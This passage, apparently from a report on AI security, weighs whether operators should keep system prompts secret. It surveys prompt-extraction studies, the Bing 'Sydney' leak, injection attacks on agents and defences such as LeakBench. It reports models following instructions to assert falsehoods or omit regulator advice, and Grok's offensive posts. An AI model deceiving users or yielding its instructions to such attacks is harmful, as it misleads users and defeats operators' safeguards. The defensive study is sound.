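The Pathway case left the question unresolved. OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025 after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity suit. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the two companies settled in October 2026.

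### What would make secrecy worthwhile

Companies have commercial reasons to keep information about their systems secret, so widespread secrecy is poor evidence that secrecy prevents jailbreaks. The security argument succeeds only if operators can keep the information from attackers and attackers do worse without it.

Secrecy can't add more to an attacker's costs than the price of finding out the secret. Suppose the attacker in the table can extract the system prompt for £5 and then attack with full knowledge for an expected £10. He will spend £15 instead of £100, so secrecy adds £5 to his costs, not £90. The price of extraction may be low for system prompts, since Yang and colleagues extracted them from over 80% of the 1,200 applications they tested. Pape and colleagues also consider extraction easy, so they try to replace the prompt with a version that has the same effect on the model but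 is meaningless to anyone who steals it.

Other information may be harder to get. The model can't repeat the settings of a separate filter if they aren't in its input, although an attacker may still discover roughly what the filter blocks by testing it. The second condition also depends on the item and the attack. If a generic jailbreak works just as well on an assistant that the attacker knows nothing about, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are equal and hiding the prompt doesn't protect against that attack. Someone seeking a false refund gains more from knowing the company's rules, because the claim has to look like one the assistant would accept.

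## The case for designing as though the attacker knows everything

An operator that relies on secrecy may not know how much of its secret has leaked, as OpenEvidence found. Many security specialists therefore advise operators to assume that attackers already know how the system works, and to build it so that this knowledge does little damage. An operator can follow this advice and still keep its prompt private.

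### Kerckhoffs's principle

The advice comes from cryptography, specifically Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), a survey of military ciphers. Kerckhoffs observed that two people exchanging a few letters can use any ingenious trick, but an army needs a system that many commanders can share indefinitely. The second of his six requirements for such a system is that it must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that its users can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

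Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, codebooks and machines, as distinct from the key. The French army of his day used a codebook, and he thought that alone was reason to condemn its system. If too many people held copies, the enemy could capture one in any battle. He mentions that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. An army can replace a lost key by agreeing on another word or number, but it has to write and distribute a new codebook if it loses the old one. Even so, Kerckhoffs warned commanders not to count on changing keys in the middle of a long campaign.

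Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes from the second and third requirements that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, all easy to replace. The mathematician Claude Shannon restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

In a 2008 comment on the website of CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave another reason for hiding keys rather than designs. The odds of guessing a random key are easy to calculate. A 128-bit key, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a single guess has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right. Nobody can calculate the odds of an attacker guessing the travel company's refund rules, so the company can't know how much hiding them protects it.

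Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, largely agree with Miessler that secrecy can help but that operators shouldn't rely on it. Relying on it gives them a false sense of security, and the hidden flaw is still there for someone to discover.

### OWASP on leaked system prompts

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its 2025 list of the main risks to language model applications, similarly advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. If a leaked prompt contains a password, the real mistake was putting the password there. It is also a mistake to have the model decide, from instructions in the prompt, which users may see which records, because an attacker might get the model to show him the wrong ones without ever having read the prompt.

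OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the system and watching how it responds, as SentinelOne's testers did with the education chatbot. So hiding the exact wording protects less than the operator might think. This argument is weaker for rules that rarely affect the assistant's behaviour, such as an instruction that applies only to refund claims more than a year old.

OWASP recommends keeping credentials and permission structures in systems that the model cannot read and having an independent program inspect the model's output. Ordinary code should decide who may do what, because people can audit it and it behaves the same way every time. If an application's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP suggests using several agents, each with the least access it needs. The travel company could have one agent that answers questions about destinations and cannot open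 bookings, and another that handles refunds for customers who have logged in.

The entry is not entirely consistent, because it also says an application's internal decision-making rules should stay confidential. An operator can follow both pieces of advice by hiding the rules but not relying on them to stay hidden.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it renames the entry to "hidden context exposure" and extends it to anything in the model's input that users are not meant to see but an attacker can read back. In a summary by SecureFlag, which trains software developers in security, the new advice is to assume that attackers can discover all of this material.

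### A bank's transaction limit

In one of OWASP's examples, the system prompt of a bank's chatbot states that each user can make transactions of up to $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that attackers who learn this could exceed the limit, which is true only if the model is responsible for enforcing it.

Suppose a chatbot's prompt sets a limit on transfers, but the payment software carries out any transfer the model requests. An attacker who has read the prompt knows which rule to get around and can invent a reason why it shouldn't apply to him. Hiding the figure would hardly slow him down, because he could ask to send $20,000 and the chatbot would probably tell him the limit as it refused. He can keep trying until the model makes a mistake, which could empty the account.

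Now suppose that the payment software enforces the limit. It records *s*, the amount the user has already sent today, and accepts a new transfer of *x* dollars only if:

*s* + *x* ≤ 5,000

If the attacker sends $3,000 and then tries to send another $3,000 the same day, the software rejects the second transfer because the total would exceed the $5,000 daily limit. Reading the code would not let him exceed it.

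Designers who assume that attackers know the rule are also more likely to write it properly. If the software checked only that each transfer was below $5,000, it would allow ten transfers of $4,900, and anyone who knew the rule would soon notice. The software must also take the user's identity from the login. If it let the model supply the account number, an attacker could try to get the model to supply someone else's.

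An attacker can still take money up to the limit, as with the travel company's refunds. A thief who has taken over a customer's account can send himself $5,000 a day, or $35,000 in a week if nobody notices.

### Testing a defence against informed attackers

Researchers often assume an informed attacker when they test defences, whether or not they expect real attackers to know so much. If a defence stops every attack in a test, it may be strong or the attackers may have been weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives attackers ample computing power and assumes they know the design, so that the result reflects the defence's strength rather than the attackers' limitations. It also urges AI companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system.

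An attacker assumed to have "full knowledge" may still lack a lot of information. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, cite Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and tools. They separately vary whether he has the model's weights and whether he knows the exact task the user will set. The hotel owner, for instance, might know everything about the booking assistant's design but not what the next customer will ask it.

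Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, explain how to interpret results from fully informed attackers. Suppose such attackers defeat a defence on 30 of 100 harmful requests. A better attack might also have succeeded on some of the other 70, so the defence's worst-case robustness is at most 70%. Attackers who know less should do no better than the informed ones, so the defence's robustness against them should be at least 70%.

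The second inference holds only if the testers make good use of what they know. Hofer and colleagues attacked a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated methods. The method that used the model's weights succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the one that used only its outputs. Testers who tried only the first method would have underestimated what an attacker without the weights could do.

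Chen and colleagues also tested three open-weight models on 50 harmful requests. With four defences that handle a given input the same way each time, the models refused 0% to 2% of the requests. The researchers say these defences may still be useful, since "practical attackers usually have less information". With three other defences, which randomly alter the input, the models refused 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues don't trust those higher figures, because randomness can make successful attacks harder to find without eliminating them.

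A failed test of this kind shows an operator that an attack exists, but not how often its own users will find one. The 2025 study *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* instead models an attacker with limited money and leaves out attacks that need inside access, unusual expertise or a lot of computing. The choice of attacker may matter less for agents. Hossain and colleagues point out that several high-impact attacks on agents, including prompt injection and the misuse of tools, need only black-box access.

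### Why a guardrail has no key

Kerckhoffs could tell armies to stop depending on a secret system because they would still have a secret key. A language model's guardrail usually has no such key. Someone who finds a message that gets past the travel company's filter can reuse or share it. The company can retrain the filter to catch that message, but that changes the design, and the new version may have other gaps. Gantmann and Akhawe say that people often forget the replaceable key when they apply Kerckhoffs's principle to modern systems, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to an English edition of his work.

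Bergadano, a computer scientist, proposed giving a machine-learning system a secret key as an extra input, so that an attacker could know the algorithm and the data but not the key. Some defences against prompt injection also rely on a secret. One asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and takes failure as a sign of an injection. Nasr and colleagues defeated both of the secret-based defences they tested. An attacker may be able to write text that passes a detector's check whatever the secret is, whereas a good cipher makes it infeasible to read a message without the key.

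Mathematical guarantees for guardrails are also weak so far. Chen and colleagues could prove that a harmful-content detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o would keep its verdict if an attacker changed about two tokens, on average. For a detector based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was about six, but in that test the attacker could alter only the end of the message, while real attackers can rewrite all of it.

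One reply is that operators should look for the key outside the model. A customer's password is a real key because it is secret and replaceable. So is the credential that lets the booking assistant use the payments service. Neither has to appear in the model's input, and the code that checks them can be public. The bank's $5,000 limit doesn't need a key. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose that untrusted text should never directly authorise an action. The model can use such text as evidence or to draft a plan, but the application's code should check whether the action is within scope.

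Tests discussed in "Whether a system can be held to its scope when the scope is known" give this reply some support. In one of them, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the only defence that never failed was code that scanned each response for secret content before the user saw it. But this defence works only if the operator can specify what the code should look for.

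### What permission checks cannot define

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend fixed controls "wherever a security property can be expressed outside the model", but operators can't express everything they care about in this way. A chatbot that teaches chemistry can explain how to make a poison without using a tool or accessing anyone's account, and a rule that allows it to write about chemistry would allow that answer too. Catching the answer requires judging what the text means and how a person could use it. At the scale of a public chatbot, another model usually has to make that judgment, and attackers can fool that model too. The operator could block a list of words instead, but attackers would rephrase their requests and students would lose legitimate answers.

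Permission checks also work poorly when an attacker misuses an action the system is supposed to perform. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can still make it send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL, the defence the paper examines, therefore considers where data came from when it checks each tool call. For example, the booking assistant could refuse to email a customer's details to an address it found in a hotel description.

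Tracking data in this way would not stop a customer who lies about why he missed his ferry. He is using his own account and is allowed to ask for a refund, and the payments service cannot check whether he was ill that morning. The company could have an employee approve such claims, which would add to its wage bill and slow refunds, or it could let the assistant decide and accept some losses below the £200 limit. If it lets the assistant decide, it still has a reason to hide the criteria from dishonest customers.

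## The case for publishing instructions and limits

Some people think operators should publish their assistants' instructions and limits, as well as designing for attackers who already know them. Outsiders could then report mistakes, and users could see what the operator has told the assistant to do. Users could also learn about limits in advance. A bank can enforce a transfer limit in code without telling anyone, but customers may then first hear of it when a payment fails.

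The design still has to come first, because publishing a limit that only the model enforces would help attackers get around it.

### What the security field learned from openness

Hall and colleagues base their case for openness in AI on the experience of computer security, where specialists spent decades resisting companies that wanted to keep their designs secret. They warn that relying on secrecy creates false confidence. They also argue that secrecy does damage in the longer term, because fewer people look for flaws in a secret design and the designers of other systems can't learn from those flaws.

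The first part of this argument is usually called Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Many companies now invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay them for what they find. RSA, an early encryption company, offered prizes for finding weaknesses in its systems, and people eventually claimed them.

They cite the history of anonymised data as an example. Companies once assumed they could safely publish user records after removing the names. Researchers then identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released. These published attacks persuaded companies to take the risk seriously, and organisations now seem less willing to release data that would do damage if someone identified the people in it.

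Hall and colleagues cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who has noted that publishing a program's code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix bugs promptly. A travel company's published system prompt might not attract many careful readers. The second condition is even harder to meet, because some weaknesses of language models, such as prompt injection, may never have a lasting fix.

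Outsiders also need permission to test the published instructions and limits. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find vulnerabilities. An operator that published its prompt but threatened to sue anyone who probed the assistant would get little of the benefit of publishing.

Hall and colleagues favour the security field's usual procedure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes it after the company has had time to fix it. They also want developers to publish a threat model, a statement of which attacks a system is designed to withstand and which it is not, though they do not ask companies to disclose every detail. The travel company's threat model might say that code caps refunds at £200 and that nothing checks whether a customer was really ill. The first statement is harmless,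 but the second would interest cheats as well as auditors.

Hall and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Many AI systems work by optimising a measurable stand-in for what their developers want, and people who know the measure can game it. They say that security has no good parallel for this, because publishing a cipher's design does not make the cipher worse at its job. Their argument also relies on experience that they say survives partly as "folklore and institutional memory". They did not measure whether openness has made any AI system safer.

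### What AI companies publish

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude chat products in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). It keeps the old versions online, so anyone can see what has changed. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models and found a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics. Anthropic had added it within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. Without the published history, he would have had little to compare.

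The current prompts are detailed. In the 9 November 2026 entry of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an English prompt on a page with an Indonesian title, Anthropic tells Claude not to work on malicious code, even for education, and to explain that its chat product does not allow this even for legitimate purposes. A security teacher who reads the rule does not need to ask. Anthropic also discloses that, as a safety measure, it may redirect some questions intended for its more capable Fable 5 models to Opus 5. It says the safeguards are set cautiously and sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

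But the published text is incomplete. It covers the Claude website and mobile apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which a company like the travel operator would use to access the model. Willison notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office work. Those agents can do more damage than a chatbot, so outsiders arguably have more reason to inspect their instructions.

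Even the chat prompts have gaps. Willison noticed that the newer one no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the model could still describe detailed rules for using it. When he asked where the rules came from, the model replied that Anthropic adds separate instructions, not in the published prompt, for whichever tools and features are switched on. That would explain what he saw, though models' descriptions of themselves can be wrong.

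xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started publishing the prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025. Grok had been bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Two months later Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a collection of his blog posts, includes his attempt to find the cause. He looked through the published prompt and guessed that the problem was an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI's own explanation blamed different text, including a line about not being afraid to offend people, which did not appear anywhere in the published history.

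Willison had read the prompt closely and still got the cause wrong, because he reasonably assumed that xAI had published the relevant part. An incomplete published prompt can therefore give readers false confidence. xAI published its next corrections, including an instruction that Grok should not base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Willison suggested that xAI update its public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, as its manual process was clearly not working. That would prevent accidental omissions, though readers would still have to trust that xAI had included every prompt.

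OpenAI instead publishes general rules for its models in the *Model Spec*, without the exact instructions in any one product. Anthropic published a similar document, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. Willison recalls that a user had already got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a document about its character, which the model had apparently absorbed in training.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* also keeps operators' instructions confidential. By default, OpenAI's models should not show users the text of an operator's message. They may share harmless details, such as the names of the available tools, unless the operator has forbidden it. So users can read OpenAI's general rules but not a particular operator's instructions.

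OpenAI is inconsistent about its own prompts. In July 2025 Willison asked ChatGPT for the instructions behind its new study mode and got what he took to be the real text. OpenAI seemed not to mind. The next month he found that GPT-5 was apparently receiving a hidden prompt, which contained at least the date, even when developers used it through the API. He complained that, as a developer, he wanted to know everything that went into the model. If the travel company built on GPT-5, it could publish its own instructions in full and still leave out some that it had never seen.

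### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

In October 2026 Redact, a company that sells data-deletion software, found instructions for an AI in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages. Browsers received the text but did not display it. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes how Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden passages on 80 of them. Saltman runs Redact, which has a commercial interest in people wanting their data deleted, but anyone can check the copies of the pages that the Internet Archive saved.

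One passage concerned people who wanted to delete their accounts but had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp only allows deletion in the app on the user's main phone, so these people have to wait for WhatsApp to remove the account. It removes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The visible help page explained this. In the hidden text, WhatsApp also told the AI not to recommend "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority", and not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually.

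A second passage applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. From then on the AI was not to discuss privacy laws, even if the user brought them up.

WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe tells users the opposite, that they have the right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another competent authority. Article 77 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives them this right. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that the conflict over deletion is narrower. The policy gives users a right to request erasure, while the hidden text only stopped the AI from suggesting that WhatsApp could do it for them.

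WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot and had appeared on the pages because of a bug. A spokesperson said the company wanted its chatbots "not to offer legal advice". That aim is reasonable, since a chatbot that misstates the law could mislead users and embarrass the company. But it explains the second passage better than the first, because telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp does it in its own policy.

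Most of the 102 passages were mundane (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*). Some clarified words that people confuse, and one protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. The two controversial instructions could have harmed users, but nobody has shown that the chatbot followed them, because Redact read the instructions and not the chatbot's answers.

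The case for secrecy is very weak here. Hiding the instruction did not protect the system, because an attacker gains nothing by learning that a chatbot won't mention a regulator. Users, however, could have looked elsewhere for advice if they had known that the chatbot was leaving something out.

Publicity had some effect. All the hidden passages disappeared from the pages between 15 and 18 October, shortly before Redact published its findings. But WhatsApp described the bug as the text appearing on public pages, so fixing it does not show that the chatbot stopped receiving the instructions. The text was also attached to help articles, so WhatsApp could have published a main system prompt without revealing any of it.

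Such hidden instructions may matter more if a model will mislead people on an operator's behalf. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that in at least some circumstances the model followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did. WhatsApp's instructions were milder because they told the chatbot to leave something out, but a user would find an omission harder to spot than a false statement.

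### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure, though much less than advocates of openness want. Under Article 50, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must make sure those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and offers or uses it under their own name. The travel company would probably qualify even though it rents the underlying model.

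The Act also has rules on stating a system's intended purpose and limitations, but they apply to fewer systems. Article 13 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to supply instructions that explain the system's intended purpose, how accurate it is and what could make it fail. These instructions go to the organisations that use the system, so a rejected applicant may not see them. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for recruitment and credit systems. An ordinary booking assistant is not on the high-risk list, so neither date affects the travel company.

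Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025, and the Act lets developers protect their trade secrets when fulfilling it. The travel company should therefore learn something about the model it rents, but its customers have no right to the same documents.

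None of these articles requires an operator to publish its system prompt. A WhatsApp user could know that the support chatbot was an AI without knowing that WhatsApp had told it not to recommend a regulator. The GDPR gives that user a right to complain, and the privacy policy mentions that right, but someone who has just lost a phone is more likely to ask the chatbot than to read the policy.

### Whether published rules help attackers

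The obvious objection to publishing instructions is that attackers can read them too. Willison (2025) observes in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that a system prompt often resembles a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to. An attacker could use it as a list of past weaknesses and try the latest additions first, assuming Anthropic has had the least time to test them. Willison's tool for comparing prompts, which checks for changes daily, makes those additions easy to find.

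How much publishing helps attackers is an empirical question, discussed in "How much knowledge of the system helps an attacker". It depends partly on what they would have known otherwise. Anyone can ask Claude to write malware and see that it refuses. Where an attacker can easily extract a prompt, as Yang and colleagues did with most of the applications they tested, secrecy mainly keeps the prompt from people who would never try to extract it. Publishing still saves attackers some effort, and it helps those who lack the skill or patience to extract the prompt themselves.

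Operators can also write rules that work almost as well after attackers have read them. Anthropic sometimes adds warnings to a conversation when a classifier detects a problem, and the published Opus 5 prompt lists six kinds without specifying exactly what triggers each classifier. The list could help an attacker forge a warning. But Anthropic also states in the prompt that it never sends a warning that loosens Claude's restrictions, so Claude should distrust any message that claims to loosen them. An attacker who reads this learns that Claude has instructions to reject the most useful kind of forgery. However, unlike a restriction enforced in code, this rule works only if the model follows it.

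This suggests a way to handle the travel company's refund claims, where the gaming problem that Hall and colleagues raised is most serious. Customers need to know the conditions for a refund, and the company presumably prints them in its terms already, but a dishonest customer can read them too and claim to have been ill. The company could publish the conditions and the £200 limit but withhold the signs that make it send a claim to an employee, such as several illnesses in one summer. The drawback is that an honest customer who had been ill three times would not know why her refund was taking so long.

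## Whether operators can keep the information from attackers

The best-known leak of a system prompt came in February 2023, within days of Microsoft launching a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, in its Bing search engine. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used a prompt injection to make the chatbot print its instructions, according to OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023). The instructions included the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and told it not to disclose that name. Willison (2023) quoted another rule, which told Sydney to refuse to reveal or change its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

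At first outsiders could not be certain that the text was real, because a language model can invent plausible instructions. Microsoft confirmed a few days later that the prompt was genuine, according to an update to a news report in the AI Incident Database. BGR reports that Sydney was the codename of an earlier Microsoft chat project.

Microsoft had used the simplest defence, telling the model to keep its instructions secret. Many operators still do this, and researchers have since measured how well it works.

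### Leaks from 1,200 applications

In a study published in June 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 200 deployed applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They selected for popularity and for a spread of categories and functions, so this was not a simple random sample. They had only an ordinary user's access and did not know the applications' instructions beforehand. They sent each application a set of extraction requests that people had already posted in public security communities, and repeated every request ten times because a model's answers vary.

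They then checked whether the text they got back was the real prompt. They asked the developer when they could. Otherwise, they required the same content to appear in at least seven of the ten repetitions, and two researchers had to read the logs separately and agree. A model that makes up its instructions will often make up different ones each time, so consistency is good evidence that the text is real, though not proof.

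Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81.0% on the most resistant platform to 93.5% on the least, but Yang and colleagues do not say which platform was which. Studies of OpenAI's store alone give similar figures. Wu and colleagues got most leading custom GPTs to output their instructions with one plain request. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites a survey of 14,904 custom GPTs that found 92.2% of them vulnerable.

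In about 52% of the applications that leaked, or some 553, the developer had told the model to keep its instructions private. This figure doesn't show how much that helped, because outsiders can't tell how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had the same instruction. Even if all 136 had it, 553 of the 689 applications with the instruction leaked, or 80%, so it protected at most one in five of them.

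Few of the leaked prompts contained anything dangerous by itself. About 17 applications (1.6%) leaked access keys or similar secrets, and eight or nine (0.8%), mostly on one platform, leaked internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections. Another 4.7% exposed private reference documents, and 2.9% exposed developers' personal details, including phone numbers and home addresses.

All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but Yang and colleagues had not heard of any fixes when they published. OpenAI's public policy on rewards for reporting bugs explains part of the difficulty. OpenAI considers model safety problems a poor fit for such rewards because they are not separate bugs that a programmer can fix directly. The researchers also wrote to 368 developers. Many who replied were surprised that users could see their prompts. Some then deleted personal details or cancelled exposed keys,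 including the developer of the travel-planning application with a mapping key in its prompt.

### Why telling the model to keep quiet often fails

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. When a language model writes a token, it draws on all the earlier text, but gives some tokens more weight than others. This weighting is called attention. The model gives each earlier token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

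*aᵢ* = exp(*ℓᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*ℓⱼ*)

The exponential magnifies differences between scores. If a word in the attacker's request scores 3 and a word in the developer's instruction scores 1, the attacker's word gets exp(2), or about 7.4, times as much attention.

The researchers measured how the model divided its attention between the developer's instruction to keep the prompt private and the attacker's request. If *A*_def is the average attention on each token of the instruction and *A*_adv the average on each token of the request, their measure is:

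defence attention ratio = *A*_def / (*A*_def + *A*_adv)

A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention. In the invented example it would be about 0.12.

Yang and colleagues combined 10 system prompts, 200 extraction requests and 100 protective instructions, which made 200,000 cases for each of three small open-weight models. Relative attention to the protective instruction tended to be lower when the attack succeeded than when the model refused, and the difference was already visible at the first token of the reply. They call this shift "attention drift".

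They also traced where it arises. The model's internal representations of the two texts did not favour either. A clear gap appeared only when the model scored each token against what it was about to write. The model is about to answer the user, so the user's words tend to match better than a standing rule does. The gap in scores was small: in Mistral 7B, for example, tokens with scores of zero or more averaged 0.62 for the request and 0.52 for the instruction. But most tokens score below zero, and softmax gives them almost no attention. It concentrates the weight on the few that score well, and more of those belong to the request.

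This explains why a model can follow a polite request over a firmly worded rule. But the evidence is mostly correlational. A model that is going to comply with a request would probably attend to it closely anyway, so the low ratio could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. All three models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026.

Tests of protective instructions on other models give mixed results. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on four leading models from early 2026. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt made the extracted text only 6% less similar to the real prompt on average, while an instruction describing known attacks made it 18.4% less similar. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), an explicit instruction greatly weakened all the attacks, but the researchers had not designed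 any of them to get round a defence. An instruction may therefore stop people who try a few known requests and give up, but do much less against someone who adapts.

### Which models can keep a secret

Operators can also choose a model that follows their instructions better. Serpa and colleagues compared models by giving each one the same secret to guard. They used the 6 October 2026 catalogue of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models through one API. The catalogue held 363 models after they removed duplicates.

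Each model received a short system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it to anyone in any form. A human researcher directed the attacker, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model. The agent could try different approaches, hold multi-turn conversations and react to refusals. A program checked each reply for the exact code and hid the code from the agent, so the agent could not carry it from one model to the next.

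The agent obtained the code from 296 models, or 82% of the catalogue. Another 50 kept the code, and 17 could not take part, for example because they worked only with audio. Excluding those 17, the failure rate is 86%. Most failures came early. Seven prepared approaches accounted for 234 of them, and each successful conversation took only one or two messages, so secrecy would have added almost nothing to an attacker's work.

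The 50 models that resisted were much harder to extract a code from. In a later stage, the researcher guided the agent's attempts on the most resistant models, and about 2,700 conversations produced only one more code. About half of the 50 were OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also didn't reveal the code. Older models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, revealed it.

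Newer models were not always better at keeping the code secret. GPT-5 kept it, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not. This may be partly luck, since Serpa and colleagues did not systematically repeat each approach on every model. They stress that a failure shows only that a model put a user's request above the operator's instruction at least once, and that a model that kept the code may have resisted only the approaches they tried. One of the 50 models behaved in a way that might let an attacker work out the code without the model printing it.

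The 82% comes from a catalogue that includes small models and models specialised for role play, which a travel company would be unlikely to choose for its booking assistant, so it doesn't describe the market. The code was also meaningless. A model might guard something it recognised as a credit card number more carefully, or it might be worse at guarding a long set of refund rules that it has to use in every conversation. The test counted only exact copies of the code, so it cannot show whether a model that keeps a code secret would also avoid describing its rules.

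The most useful result for an operator is how much models differ in resisting prompt extraction. If the travel company built its assistant on a cheap older model, it should assume that anyone who wants the prompt can get it. On one of the more resistant models, the exact text may take far more effort to obtain. The company can't count on this protection lasting, because attackers' methods improve too.

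### What protection costs in usefulness

Operators who cannot rely on the model alone can add other defences. Yang and colleagues built LeakBench to test whether these defences stop leaks and whether the application still works with them in place. The benchmark contains 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 extraction requests for each model, and about 5,000 ordinary requests that fit the prompts' purposes. They tested seven existing defences on the same three small models they had used to study attention.

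Four of the seven defences add text to the prompt, such as a decoy prompt or strings of meaningless words. PromptKeeper checks each reply for statistical signs of a leak and writes a new reply if it finds them. The last two replace the readable prompt. Pape and colleagues use an obfuscated version, and SysVec feeds the instructions into the model's internal calculations as numbers.

The table gives results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model scored each measure from 1 to 10. Leakage measures how much of the prompt was revealed, so lower is better. Higher scores are better for answer quality and consistency with the undefended application. The table also includes a plain protective instruction and AREA, Yang and colleagues' own defence.

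| Defence | Leakage | Answer quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain protective instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Random insertion | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Fake prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Only local lookup | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
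| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The four methods that add text left the application working well but let most attacks through. Yang and colleagues think their designers had older, more obvious requests in mind. PromptKeeper did better on the other two models, with leakage scores of about 2.5, but answer quality on those models fell to between 4 and 4.5. It relies on ordinary replies being statistically similar, but replies from real applications vary a lot, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones as leaks.

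The two methods that replace the prompt almost eliminated leaks but made the answers noticeably worse. They learn to imitate the prompt's effect from a limited set of examples, and a long prompt can contain rules that those examples don't cover. If the travel company replaced its prompt, the assistant might handle common refunds correctly but fail to apply the rule for claims more than a year old.

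AREA keeps the original prompt and adds two things to it. The first is a protective instruction with a set sentence to use as a refusal. The second is a soft prompt, which is a short series of numbers that the model processes like words but that does not correspond to any text. Training adjusts those numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged, and tries to minimise:

*λ*ₜ*L*ₜ + *λ*_b*L*_b + *λ*ᵤ*L*ᵤ

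*L*ₜ falls as the first token of the reply attends more to the protective instruction than to the user's message. *L*_b falls as the model becomes more likely to answer an extraction request with the preset refusal. *L*ᵤ measures how far answers to ordinary requests differ from those of the undefended application. The three *λ* values weight these terms.

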